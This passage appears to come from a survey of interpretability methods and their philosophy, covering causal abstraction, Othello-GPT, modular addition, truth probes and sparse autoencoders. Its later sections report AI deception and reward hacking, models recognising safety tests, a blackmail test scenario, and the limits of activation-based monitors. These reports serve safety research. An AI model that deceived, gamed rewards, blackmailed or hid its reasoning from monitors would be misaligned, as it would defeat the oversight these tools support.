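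For Geiger and colleagues, a good explanation also predicts what a system will do on untested inputs. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the child should also solve it with arrows that point up or down. Similarly, a language model that judges whether a price falls between two numbers should still do so when the currency changes from dollars to lira. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps help predict whether a model will get such variants right.

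Sutter and colleagues' own results support this test. The non-linear map's IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, but the map did generalize to new sentences with familiar names. The outcome of the test therefore depends on how different the new inputs are, and a larger map trained on more names might pass a harder version.

Geiger and colleagues say in their defence that Sutter and colleagues found the necessary maps strikingly hard to learn, but this was true of only one algorithm. That algorithm copies the first item and computes everything else in one step, and its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. For the other algorithms, the non-linear maps reached high or perfect scores. The argument for demanding generalization is stronger than the argument that complicated maps will fail by themselves.

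### Rival explanations

Several explanations may fit the same evidence even without maps as flexible as those in the theorem. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match several subspaces within it.

More than one explanation can fit the same results for two reasons. First, the evidence may be too thin, which leaves the explanation underspecified, and another experiment could help. In the network that outputs x, patching the third entry and patching the diagonal direction both give 5, so we can't tell from those two results which one the network relies on. We can tell by copying the first two entries together. Second, the behaviour may be overdetermined, meaning that more than one mechanism can produce it, as with the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. Further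 experiments can describe both mechanisms but won't reduce them to one, because the network contains both.

Researchers have to make assumptions to rule out rivals. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list some that interpretability papers commonly rely on. When researchers use activation patching, they assume that the patch does not switch on a normally inactive parallel pathway, an assumption that fails in the subspace illusion. When they use DAS, they assume that training finds a real match between the network and the algorithm, not an accident of the search. Lin and Liu argue that papers often report a good score, such as a high IIA, as though it established these assumptions.

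They checked how often papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Of ten well-known papers, none had a section devoted to these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Only two papers, one by Makelov and colleagues and one by Canby and colleagues on the reliability of probing interventions, clearly distinguished a good score from a justified causal claim. Both set out to show how such methods fail.

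A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this is weak evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section in the main text would rarely be visible. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The audit of ten papers did search the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately, and only one person coded them. The evidence supports their claim that prominent papers have left important assumptions unstated, but it does not show how common this is in the field.

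Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. They concede that such sections could become boilerplate. For DAS, though, authors could easily state the most important item, which is the kind of map the search allowed.

### One network, three verdicts

Choosing a map means adopting a theory about what features are. Researchers first looked for causal abstractions in neural networks by matching variables to groups of individual neurons. DAS matches variables to directions instead, in line with the linear representation hypothesis. Non-linear maps would suit features that are neither neurons nor directions.

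Sutter and colleagues tried all three on one small network that had learned the puzzle with two pairs. Matching variables to neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. With rotations, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests that the third layer no longer holds the result of each comparison in a usable form. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The weights, inputs and algorithm were the same each time, so the apparent disappearance of the comparisons in the third layer depends on the assumption that features are linear.

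Assuming the wrong number of dimensions can have a similar effect. On the circle of days, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). Copying both coordinates from Thursday into Monday turns Monday into Thursday. A researcher who assumes the day is stored in one dimension, and copies only the first coordinate, gets (−0.90, 0), which matches no day. The model's answers may then be wrong and the IIA low, and the researcher might conclude that this layer does not store the day.

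Matching a network to an algorithm is therefore the least durable of the methods considered so far. The output after a patch remains a fact about the network, as it does when a researcher copies a whole attention head. But IIA summarizes the best result a search found among the maps it was allowed to try, and a different theory of features would allow different maps. Rotations give the search too much freedom if Cammarata is right that neurons are the natural units, and they may be too restrictive if important features are curved.

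A variable that needs a non-linear map has been found in small recurrent networks, but Geiger and colleagues know of none in pretrained language models, which is some reason to trust results based on rotations for now. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity. If the theory of how networks represent features changed, researchers who had used DAS would need to repeat the search with a different kind of map, and the result might favour a different algorithm.

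## Which findings have held up

Researchers have changed how they think about features since several of these findings first appeared, and the later history of those findings shows which parts lasted and what the methods are good for. A result can help researchers understand how a network computes its output, control what the network does, or predict something, such as whether an answer is false. Many results have done one of these well and the others badly.

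### Othello boards

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "E3". The network was never given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

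Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT keeps track of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Small MLP probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT has a non-linear representation of the board.

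A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
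| MLP | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

Arithmetic explains why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and s are equal. If the activation stores m and s as separate entries, a small MLP can read the colour but a linear probe can't, as in the earlier example of two numbers that are each 1 or −1. A linear probe could still identify empty squares. About 47% of squares are filled, so a probe that identified every empty square but assigned colours to discs at random would have an error rate of about 23.5%, which is close to what both papers measured.

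Both papers also tested whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the MLP probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, repeating this at each later layer. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for that square at every layer. Both groups compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board and counted the mismatches. When a disc was flipped on the board but the activations were left unchanged, there were 2.723 errors on average. The gradient method reduced this to 0.12, and adding a direction reduced it to 0.10. For erasing a disc, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.11 with the gradient method and 0.02 with an added direction. Li and colleagues' edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, so the network was not just relying on memorized positions from training.

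The claims that the board state can be decoded from the activations and that the network uses it both held up after researchers relabeled the board from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of by black and white. The claim that the representation is non-linear did not hold up, although the original measurements were correct and a linear probe still can't decode black and white from these activations. The correction came from the new labels and didn't require a new network or a new theory of features.

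Later work supports the revised account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 99.5% accuracy with the same labels, and success even in a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports more direct evidence that language models learn the board, based on seven kinds of model trained on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (November 2025) treats a linear representation of the board as established.

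However, the network does not always seem to work out the board before the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the correct moves are often readable at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still works in these late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network probably combines several methods, much as GPT-2 small has backup heads for its name movers.

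Othello-GPT is therefore a strong case of prediction and control, but only a partial case of understanding. Nanda and colleagues explained one part of the computation. Attention heads in the first layer pass information to later positions about which squares have already been played. Their output for a move points almost directly away from the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. Nanda and colleagues did not find a comparable explanation of how the network computes which discs have flipped, though it also encodes the flips linearly.

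### Clocks and pizzas

Networks that learn modular addition come closer to full understanding. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and a different group of colleagues took apart a one-layer transformer that adds numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. They found that it places each number a on circles, at the points

(cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk / 113

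for five values of k. It then combines the two numbers to give each possible answer c a score of

cos(w(a + b − c))

This is 1 when c is correct and usually lower otherwise, and summing over the five circles makes the correct answer stand out. Removing these five frequencies ruined the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, 2023) then showed that networks with the same circles can add in different ways. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles, as above, while the "pizza" algorithm averages the two points.

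On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 and 11 + 3 both give 2. The average of the points for 9 and 5 is halfway from the centre to 7, and the average of the points for 11 and 3 is halfway from the centre to 1. Both averages are on the line through 7 and 1. Each sum has its own line, so the network can compute the answer from the line that the average falls on.

The method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The average of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the average of 8 and 2, although the sums are 2 and 10. In general, the pizza algorithm gives an answer the score

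|cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

so its confidence falls as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. No two hours are exactly opposite on a clock with 113 of them, and the network's other circles can help with pairs that are nearly opposite on one.

Researchers can use the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart, because the distance between a and b affects the scores only in a pizza network. Zhong and colleagues found that the algorithm a network learned depended on design choices such as how much it could rely on attention. In 2025, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the clock and pizza algorithms are both instances of a more abstract algorithm.

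All three claims about the circles have held up. Researchers can read the circles from the activations, the networks depend on them, and the numbers do have a circular form. The original account of the first network studied also stands. However, the natural assumption that other networks trained on the same task would use the circles in the same way was wrong, so finding the circles in a new network with a probe does not show which algorithm it uses.

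### Truth and deception

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reported probes that judged whether statements were true with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model, on topics left out of training. In response, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that such probes did poorly on statements containing "not".

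In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues traced this failure to a second direction. One direction separates true statements from false ones in general. The other also separates them, but it reverses for negated statements. In a simplified version with one entry for each direction, a probe trained only on affirmative statements might learn the weights (0.5, 1):

| Statement | Activation | Probe's score | Probe's answer |
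|---|---|---|---|
| affirmative, true | (1, 1) | 1.5 | true |
| affirmative, false | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | false |
| negated, true | (1, −1) | −0.5 | false |
| negated, false | (−1, 1) | 0.5 | true |

The probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Training on both kinds would force it to rely on the first entry. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, which uses both directions, reached 94% accuracy on simple factual statements.

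Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to detect truth without labels by searching for a probe that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers, since exactly one of them should be true. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that many properties unrelated to truth also satisfy this condition, so the condition alone cannot identify truth. When they added a randomly chosen, irrelevant word to each question, the method often sorted the questions by that word.

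The best results come from probes for a narrower target. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple examples of honest and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B. They tested it on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading, and its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

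Even so, they judged the probe insufficient as a robust defence. If 100 out of a million responses were deceptive, it would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in every hundred flagged responses would be deceptive. The probe could still be useful for choosing which responses to examine more closely, but it would be a poor basis for automatic punishment or shutdown.

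Probes can clearly decode something related to truth from a model's activations, and there is some evidence that models use it. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark made a model treat false statements as true by moving its activations along a probe's direction. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing a truth probe's direction changed some of the model's answers but did not make the model more honest.

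The claim that a model has a single "truth direction" has held up worst. Researchers had to replace the single direction with at least two, and they still can't be sure that any of them represents truth rather than something that usually accompanies it. So far, these probes have been shown only to predict successfully on material similar to their tests and to allow crude control of the model's behavior.

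### Interpretable features in untrained networks

Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find features without anyone having to name them first. To judge the results, they often use a second language model, which writes a description of what activates each direction in the autoencoder's dictionary. The model is then given passages with some words highlighted and uses the description to judge whether those words activated the direction. A high score means that the description is a good guide to which words activate the direction.

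In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The automated interpretability scores for the real and random versions largely overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. To check the scoring, Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

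A random network can score well because it preserves structure that is already in text. If the starting activation h is a sum of a few word features, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, multiplying it by a random matrix M gives

Mh = x₁(MW₁) + x₂(MW₂) + …

The directions are new, but the same few features are present in the same amounts. A sparse autoencoder could recover a feature that responds to the word "green", and a second language model could easily describe it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make activations sparser, but they do not determine which effect matters more.

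Trained and random networks did differ in how abstract their features were. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. A feature that responds to only one word scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four words scores 2 bits. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks but stayed low in random ones. The result undermines the inference that a high average score means the features reflect something the network had learned, but because of this difference in spread, the researchers don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from training.

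It is also unclear whether the features in a dictionary are properties of the network or artifacts of training the dictionary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. In dictionaries with 131,000 features, only about 30% matched. Cammarata disputes the premise of superposition. In the circuit used to introduce the idea, the network seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons, but he now says no later neuron reads the combination.

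A feature that activates on a prompt does not necessarily affect the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features in a related kind of dictionary that both respond to green things and promote the word "green". When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connects mostly to features for writing colours as code. When the question was about the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

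The same researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features, with one influential feature in each, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by likely influence. A score of 0 is perfect, and random ranking would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given examples of texts that activate each feature, and 0.355 when also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. The usual descriptions were therefore almost no help in judging which features in these groups were influential, though the groups were deliberately difficult and most features may be easier to judge.

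### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

If sparse autoencoders separate concepts more cleanly than ordinary activations do, they should make concepts easier to detect or control. Three 2025 studies compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on 113 datasets, including under conditions that should favour sparse autoencoders, such as very few examples or many wrong labels. Sparse autoencoders did best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard probes did not reliably improve results. They had also looked promising for finding badly labelled data and accidental correlations, but simpler methods did so about as well.

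The setback that Sharkey described came from a Google DeepMind report by Lewis Smith and colleagues, which tested whether probes could detect harmful requests from users. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on kinds of prompts they had not been trained on. Probes limited to about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations than on the raw activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

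AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested both detection and steering on Google's Gemma models. The difference between average activations was among the best ways to detect a concept. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that changed activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, disputes the steering result.

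These poor results apply to sparse autoencoders, not to interpretability methods in general. Linear probes and differences between averages are also interpretability methods, and they did better in most of the comparisons. The tests also favour methods that start from labeled examples, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Sparse autoencoders are meant to be most useful when researchers don't know what to look for.

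In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but did worse than linear probes and steering vectors when his team already knew the concept they were looking for. These suggestions can be valuable even if the autoencoder's features don't match the network's own, as long as someone then tests them in another way.

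### The pragmatic turn

Nanda gave that talk in December 2025, a day after his team at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In the post, the team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead pick problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", related problems that researchers can test on current models.

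Nanda's main example is an experiment by Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, but it recognized that it was in a test much more often than earlier models did. Researchers took the difference between activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and prompts like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, so they could measure its behaviour more realistically.

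The researchers succeeded in controlling the model's behavior without needing to know how it recognizes tests, and Nanda says the long effort at near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this success. But a little understanding would have made the result easier to interpret. If the model behaves worse after the subtraction, that may be how it acts outside tests, or the edit may have disturbed something else, such as its caution.

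Another risk of this strategy is that a successful method might depend on an accident of how today's models represent a concept. A team that measures only performance on a proxy task wouldn't discover this until the method stopped working. To address this, Nanda recommends choosing proxies that stay close to the eventual goal. He also allows exploration without a task, provided that the team checks after about two weeks whether it has found anything it can validate.

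### Monitoring

Probes are well suited to monitoring because a model already computes its activations, and applying a linear probe to them takes almost no extra computation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by a shortcut such as copying the answer or exploiting a bug. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three openly available models and three benchmarks, but its definition is broad and includes reproducing a memorized solution when the instructions say to solve the problem independently.

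The researchers first derived a direction from the difference between average activations on simple invented coding examples. To check its meaning, they searched internet text for passages that activated it strongly. One was about computers built to do well only on speed tests, and another was about an image-translation system that hid information it would need later. These passages have little in common with the coding examples except cheating, which is evidence against the idea that the direction detects some quirk of the code.

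The two passages don't establish that the feature responds to the act of cheating, since both only discuss cheating. The distinction can matter. Anthropic's researchers found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 and strengthened each one during a test scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Only one feature made it do so. That feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about describing it.

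When a probe is used as a monitor, its performance on real runs matters more than whether its label is accurate. Goodfire reports that its probes generalized well beyond their training data and caught some cases that a language model missed when it read the written reasoning. If that result holds up, the probes are successful at prediction and could also lead to control, since developers could pause a run or repair a test that rewards cheating.

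Other tools translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation h into a written description, and the other uses only that description to produce an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. In effect, this replaces the sparse autoencoder's list of directions with a paragraph of text.

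Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so in its output. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the tool did better than those without it.

The training requires only that the second copy can use the descriptions to rebuild the activation, not that they are true. A description could therefore contain a false detail that helps with the rebuilding or makes no difference to it. Heap and colleagues' result is a reason not to trust explanations just because they sound plausible. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt, and the conclusions about Opus 4.6 rest partly on those checks.

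*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes a change of direction at Anthropic similar to Google DeepMind's. The team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but according to the update this has proved difficult. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that the team increasingly has to investigate real incidents to find out why a model acted as it did.

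Translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. But Lindsey also says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor in that role would have to be right about cases that nobody checks. The audit of Opus 4.6 required less of the descriptions, because investigators needed them only to decide what to test next.

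## Realist and instrumentalist readings

A method can succeed without settling what researchers should believe about the network. For example, a monitor can catch reward hacking even if no one knows what the direction it uses represents. Realists take success as evidence that the network contains the features or algorithms in the explanation. Instrumentalists accept the explanation as a tool for prediction and control, and see no need to believe more than that.

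Realism seems to be the default in interpretability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as guided by the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand, but adds that researchers don't yet share a formal definition of such a description. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) observes that researchers who speak of "discovering" the factors behind the data sound like realists, while those who call representations artifacts of the architecture and loss function do not. Cognitive science has a similar dispute about brains. According to *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020), most cognitive scientists assume that neural representations are real, but some philosophers would drop the idea or treat it as a useful fiction.

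A researcher can also be a realist about some features and not others. Joshi and colleagues list four meanings of "feature": a neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, or a component of a circuit.

### Harding's conditions

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the part of the system that carries the information, from its content, which is what the information is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" for both. In the BERT example, the vehicle might be eight directions at layer 8, and the content might be that the subject is plural.

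Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and a test for each:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. Probing tests this by checking whether a probe can predict the property on new inputs.
- **Use.** The network uses that information for its task. The test is to remove the information, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Amnesic probing and LEACE are attempts at this.
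- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for an activation to get the property wrong. The test takes an input on which the network made a mistake, moves the activation towards the correct value, and checks whether the output improves. Steering and patching can both do this.

The test for use is demanding. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so Harding requires the edit to make every plausible probe less certain:

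H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here h is the activation, a is the edit, g is any plausible probe and H is the entropy of its prediction. If the probability a probe assigns to the subject being plural falls from 99% to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. Probes for all other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before the edit.

The output must also change in the right way. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the edit makes the two equally likely, this supports the claim that the model was using grammatical number. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the edit has changed the tense and left number intact.

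Harding gives an example of misrepresentation in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If this is because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb, moving the activation towards "noun" should make it more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the condition in reverse, so that transplanting information about a property should make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. Hao and Linzen's experiment, which made BERT choose the wrong verb form, comes close to this version.

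Harding treats the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a strict definition. No experiment can check every probe or every other property, so the evidence comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Someone can accept the conditions without being a realist, because it could turn out that no network meets them.

The third condition is the most disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. For instance, a model could represent "waltzes" correctly and still reject the sentence because of a later error.

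Geiger and colleagues keep the condition but raise a different difficulty. Suppose a network solves the puzzle about matching pairs except for one pair that it wrongly treats as the same. Researchers could say that it runs the simple algorithm and misrepresents this pair. They could also say that it runs a more complicated algorithm with the exception built in, which would match the network perfectly and involve no mistake. To call the case a misrepresentation, they have to prefer the simpler, less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler descriptions may better predict what the network will do next, which is a reason an instrumentalist could accept.

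### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in detail for realism. They hold that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealized account of its behavior on a range of inputs in terms of computations over its learned representations. On their account, a researcher's explanation can predict the right outputs and still be unfaithful, because faithfulness depends on how closely the values it gives for each layer match the network's own.

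They also require that a mechanistic explanation refer only to real things. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but it fails because there is no aether. To argue that features, unlike the aether, are real, they adapt the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s as a defence of realism about science. They apply it first to networks and then to explanations of networks.

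| | Scientific theory | Trained network | Explanation of a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success** | It accurately predicts new phenomena. | It accurately predicts data it was not trained on. | It accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and these meet Harding's conditions. |
| **Why luck is unlikely** | A theory far from the truth would succeed only by a miracle. | A network whose internal structure matched nothing in the world would succeed only by a miracle. | An explanation far from the ur-explanation would succeed only by a great coincidence. |
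| **Conclusion** | The theory is roughly true, and the things it mentions exist. | The network's representations correspond to things in the world. | The explanation roughly matches the ur-explanation. |

Each argument also rests on the premise that a straightforward explanation of success is better than a miraculous one. In science, for example, relativity's predictions are accurate enough for satellite navigation to rely on, which is a good reason to think the theory is roughly true.

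A network's success is weak evidence that it contains the particular features researchers have names for. A network that predicts text well must reflect some structure in text, but that structure may be only indirectly related to the world, like the word counts that may explain Pythia's map. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves allow that some networks memorize answers or rely on collections of faulty rules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise notes that a network may learn to predict directly from observations, without any explicit theory of the things involved.

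The application to explanations is more relevant to probing and patching, but few explanations predict the activations at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give one possible example, the account of how a small transformer performs modular addition. They acknowledge that some other explanations do worse, and that replacing part of the network with them noticeably changes its performance.

### Whether success would be a miracle

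Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest testing faithfulness in practice with the statistical tests that Claudia Shi and colleagues developed for circuits. But they warn that the significance levels used in practice may be much too lenient, because of a problem that the philosopher Colin Howson raised for the original argument. Even if false theories rarely succeed, most successful theories could be false if there are enough false theories to begin with.

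Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention this debate without working it through for networks, but the calculation is simple. Suppose that one in 1,000 candidate explanations is faithful, that faithful explanations always pass the test, and that unfaithful ones pass 5% of the time. The chance that an explanation that passes is faithful is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

If unfaithful explanations passed only once in 10,000 tries, the chance that a passing explanation is faithful would be about 91%. The assumption that one candidate in 1,000 is faithful is arbitrary, but methods such as DAS search through a very large number of candidates.

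Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann's version of the no-miracles argument avoids Howson's objection by taking into account how often theories in a field succeed. If unfaithful explanations pass a test 5% of the time and half of all explanations pass it, at most 10% of those that pass are unfaithful. Interpretability researchers can't easily use this version because they rarely publish the explanations that failed, and so don't know the overall success rate.

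Physicists cannot check how often a theory of electrons would succeed in a universe without electrons, but interpretability researchers can run the same method on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps succeeded perfectly on such networks, so the no-miracles argument gives no reason to believe the resulting explanations. The argument is much stronger for a method that regularly fails on random networks and succeeds on trained ones.

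A separate problem is that rival explanations can predict the same results. Suppose researchers have tested a language model only on sentences like "The keys near the door are rusty". The model might make the verb agree with the subject or with the first noun, and both explanations predict every result. So neither has to be true for its predictions to succeed. A sentence such as "Near the door, the keys are rusty" would distinguish them, but researchers don't always know which further test they need.

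*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point against realists without rejecting realism. A realist who wants the one true algorithm must first establish identifiability, meaning that the evidence can single that algorithm out. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one candidate. The paper cites work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues in which many incompatible circuits were both accurate and as small as possible.

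This undermines Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique. If two incompatible explanations both pass their test, either at least one is not close to the ur-explanation or there is more than one ur-explanation. Their argument also fits poorly with their own view that the best explanation depends on the researcher's concepts and goals, including the precision the researcher wants. They could reply that a single ur-explanation allows many useful summaries, but then a successful explanation might be only one of those summaries. The safest realist response is to believe only what the surviving rivals have in common. In the example, both explanations include the claim that the verb depends on the word "keys".

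### Entity realism

The philosopher Ian Hacking defended a more limited realism in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He thought scientists could be confident that electrons exist without being confident in any particular theory of them. He was convinced by an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons or positrons onto a tiny metal ball to change its charge while they looked for free quarks. The physicists were using electrons as a tool to investigate something else, and this depended only on a few well-understood effects of electrons.

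Hacking wrote about physics, so applying his argument to neural networks extends it. The closest parallel is probably Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers used a direction for "this is a test" as a tool to measure something else, misaligned behaviour. By Hacking's standard, this use is better evidence that the direction is real than showing that adding it changes the output.

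However, it is unclear what such an experiment would show to exist. The direction exists, since the researchers calculated it. A realist must also claim that the network has something corresponding to that direction, and that it has similar effects when nobody intervenes.

Successful manipulation does not establish that a network has the feature in question, because a patch can work through a dormant pathway. This happened when Makelov and colleagues patched an MLP direction in GPT-2 small. Their result shows that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the network has a feature there for the order of the names.

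The objection is less serious for electrons because physicists can manipulate and measure them in many independent ways that give consistent results. Requiring similar agreement between independent methods would help in interpretability. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream meets this requirement, because patching the whole stream and checking which heads write to the direction supported the same account. Entity realism about that direction is reasonable, at least for the kind of sentence they tested.

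Without such a requirement, Hacking's standard would be far too permissive. A sufficiently complicated map can give perfect control over a network through the variables of any algorithm that solves the task, so the variables of incompatible algorithms would all count as real.

A failed manipulation is weak evidence that a feature doesn't exist. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that networks often spread information over many neurons, and that their performance tends to decline gradually as researchers disable parts of them. Disabling one part may therefore have little visible effect even if that part helps to carry the feature.

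### Constructive empiricism and the pragmatic stance

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that science aims only for empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose claims about observable things are all true. On this view, which he called constructive empiricism, someone can accept a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. Unlike some older instrumentalists, van Fraassen held that claims about electrons are literally true or false, but he thought science doesn't need to settle which.

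Van Fraassen also answered the no-miracles argument. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the success of current theories is no more surprising than the fact that living mice run away from cats, since mice that didn't run away have not survived.

Van Fraassen's distinction applies unusually to neural networks because researchers can record and overwrite every activation, whereas they can't see electrons. If activations count as observable, a constructive empiricist can believe nearly everything that activation patching shows, including that GPT-2 small's answer depends on head L9H9, but can still decline to believe that an activation represents a plural subject or that the network really runs a particular algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar distinction from the realist side when they compare features to subatomic particles, which scientists have to posit because they can't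 see them directly.

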